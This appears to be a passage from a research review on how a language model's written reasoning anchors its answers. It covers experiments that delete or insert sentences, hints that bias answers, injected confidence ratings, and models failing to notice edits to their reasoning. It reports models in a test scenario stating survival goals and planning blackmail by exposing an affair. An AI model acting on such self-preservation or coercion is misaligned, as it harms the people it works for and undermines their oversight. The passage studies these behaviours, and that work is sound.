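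Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient type in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Plans, such as threatening to expose the affair, were harder to remove.

To measure influence, the researchers then used only continuations in which the deleted content never returned. Self-preservation statements scored 0.001 to 0.003, close to zero, while plans had more effect on the outcome. The ordinary measure had hidden this difference, making all types of sentence look about equally influential, because it lets the deleted content come back later.

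Stating the motive therefore did little to keep the models to the same course of action. But the prompt asks the model to consider how its situation affects its ability to keep pursuing its goals, so the motive may come from the prompt, whether or not the model states it in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues also caution that hidden states may represent self-preservation in ways that the text doesn't reveal.

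The same problem affects resilience as a measure of anchoring. A plan's return shows anchoring only if the earlier reasoning leads to it, but the prompt alone may lead to the plan every time. An experimenter could separate these causes by comparing how often the plan appears with the earlier reasoning and with only the prompt. The matching is also loose, because a new sentence counts as a return if its similarity to the original is above the median. A general plan may therefore be easier to match than a specific remark, especially in a long continuation.

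The prompt can account for much of an answer's stability. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral questions in reasoning mode and added a hint that favoured one answer. Agreement with that answer rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. With the hint, the answer was usually very stable, but the written reasoning contributed little to that stability.

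### Sentences that fit and sentences that don't

Macar and colleagues also tried to redirect models' reasoning by inserting a sentence that voiced doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. They used the blackmail scenario, a similar whistleblowing scenario, and mathematics problems. One of their four sources of sentences was resampling, in which the model generated many possible next sentences at the insertion point and the researchers picked those with the intended meaning.

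The table shows how often the text right after the insertion carried on as if nothing had happened.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Same model, same context (resampled) | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

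In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, models ignored resampled sentences least often. Sentence types differed more in their effect on the final decision. Foreign sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail or whistleblowing, but resampled ones sometimes eliminated these choices.

A sentence's effect seems to depend on whether it fits the place where it appears, not on which model wrote it. In the blackmail scenario, sentences that the same model had written in a different context worked no better than another model's sentences.

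But fit is hard to separate from content. One resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative", which refers to the idea just before it. A typical handwritten one was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could refer to anything. A handwritten objection to the exact plan might have worked just as well.

In mathematics, models ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Models may also often write doubts about their calculations and then carry on, so another doubt in their usual style might make little difference.

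In another 2026 comparison, which edited reasoning while the model was writing it, fixed text inserted at random points usually steered the models better than resampling did. This seems to contradict the blackmail result, but the two studies used resampling differently. In this comparison, the researchers used it to remove unwanted phrases, and the model could still express the same idea in other words. Macar and colleagues used it to find a sentence with a new meaning, which they then added to the text. The fixed text in this comparison was also inserted repeatedly, so the model had to resist its influence more than once.

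The two comparisons suggest that adding a new idea affects a model more than deleting an old one, as we'd expect if models tend to regenerate deleted content.

### Influence spread over many sentences

Some influences on a model's answer do not come from any single sentence. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, prefilled the reasoning up to each successive sentence, and had the model continue 100 times from each point.

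The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the text was prefilled. The rise was usually gradual, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had been removed, so the bias came from the prefilled text alone. Hinted reasoning also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the hint worked partly by making the model reconsider less.

The result is somewhat weaker because every text came from a run that ended in the hinted answer, and reasoning that leads to B tends to raise the chance of B whatever its origin. A useful control would have been reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Still, the experiment supports the claim that whatever the written text contains, including bias, influences what the model writes next. The model didn't immediately reject the biased reasoning, even though nothing in the question favoured it any more.

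Sentences also had mostly small effects when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. Macar and colleagues grouped similar sentences and measured each group's average effect on the probability of a yes. The most influential group, sentences stating that the question was only whether to interview the person, raised that probability by 7.5 percentage points.

### A number that makes a model reconsider

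An inserted confidence rating can change how a model's reasoning continues, even if the rating contains no information about the problem. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asked four ordinary models with 7 to 15 billion parameters to rate their confidence after every step of a mathematics solution. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each solution. Theron analysed only problems that a model solved on 15% to 85% of its attempts, which left 2,017 solutions with errors.

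The models almost never detected the errors. Their average confidence was still 95% to 99.9% at the step with the first error. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more in 8.7% of cases for the Llama model and in at most 1.6% for the others. The ratings distinguished wrong steps from right ones at the same position with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing.

Theron then cut solutions right after the error, replaced the model's ratings with fixed ones and let the model continue. In another condition, Theron kept the model's own ratings and added text saying that the step seemed to contain an error. The table shows how often the model still reached the right answer. The last column shows the results when Theron changed the rating on a correct step from 95% to 10%.

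| Model | Error rated 95% | Error rated 50% | Error rated 10% | Error pointed out | Correct step, 95% → 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 25.9% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% → 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 16.1% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% → 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% → 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% → 75.7% |

A low rating helped every model correct errors but also made it abandon some correct work. The effects were generally stronger when the prompt told the model to re-examine its steps if its rating fell below 50%. With that instruction, Llama backtracked in 92% of continuations, whether or not the step contained an error. The inserted rating made the model look for mistakes but didn't help it judge whether there was one.

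Inserting doubt is therefore useful only if something else can find the errors. Theron calculates how often a monitor would have to be right for a 10% rating to do more good than harm. For Llama without the extra instruction, the rating adds 10.2 points after errors and subtracts 13.0 points after correct steps, so the monitor must be right at least 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of the time. The thresholds for the other three models range from 36% to 67%.

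The unedited solutions also provide some evidence of anchoring. When the models continued from an error with their own ratings in place, they reached the right answer 21.4% (Qwen), 13.4% (Llama), 6.6% (Mistral) and 3.0% (Phi-4) of the time. On fresh attempts at this set of problems, they succeeded roughly 40% to 60% of the time. Harder problems produce more of the errors, which explains some of the gap. But difficulty alone can't easily explain the figures for Llama, Mistral and Phi-4, because Theron excluded any problem that a model solved on fewer than 15% of its attempts.

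After writing the error, these models were much less likely to solve a problem than if they had started again, even though the question was still in their input. Cheng and colleagues' results on persistent wrong answers are weaker evidence that errors in the text lead to later errors, because they lacked a comparison with fresh attempts. The finding may not apply to reasoning models, which check their work far more.

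### Stable under steering, sensitive to edits

If a model's written reasoning stabilises its answer, anyone who edits that reasoning can change the answer. A model's answer could therefore stay the same when its hidden states are steered, yet change when a sentence of its reasoning is edited.

Yang and colleagues' results fit this, since steering changed R1-Distill-Llama-8B's refusal behaviour much less when its reasoning stayed fixed than when the model could rewrite it.

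A direct test of whether resistance to steering and sensitivity to edits rise together would use one model and one set of questions. The experimenter would first steer the model toward a wrong answer with its reasoning fixed, then, without steering, insert a sentence that argues for the same answer. The experimenter would repeat both steps at several points in the reasoning.

An inserted sentence may not always change the model's answer, because other text still supports the original one. Anchoring should therefore also protect a model against small edits. Edits are most likely to change the answer if they change a plan, add up over many sentences or make the model reconsider what it has written.

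### Insertions that models set aside

Models can also disregard much longer insertions. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model always gave the same answer. They then prefilled reasoning that argued for the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position 49% of the time.

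Models often resisted inserted text without identifying it as foreign when the researchers asked afterwards. Across models, how well a model detected insertions was almost unrelated to how strongly it tended to resist them (a correlation of 0.08). An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while a conflict with the model's usual preference mainly affected whether it returned to that preference.

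This return to the usual answer must come from the question and from what the model learned in training. It isn't anchoring, because the reasoning text supported the opposite answer.

Large reasoning models are also poor at noticing edits when asked to look for them. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2. They modified half of the reasoning texts and warned the models of possible changes. Accuracy was generally only a little above the chance level of 50%, and often no better than chance even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. The models were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own.

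*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) points out that balancing modified and unmodified texts matters in such tests, because models tend to answer yes when asked if they noticed something.

When Napa and colleagues told the models that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, the models found it 42.5% to 89.5% of the time. They almost never found a paraphrased step or the place where a step was missing. Edits that fit their surroundings are much harder to notice, and in the blackmail scenario they were also the ones that changed the model's decision.
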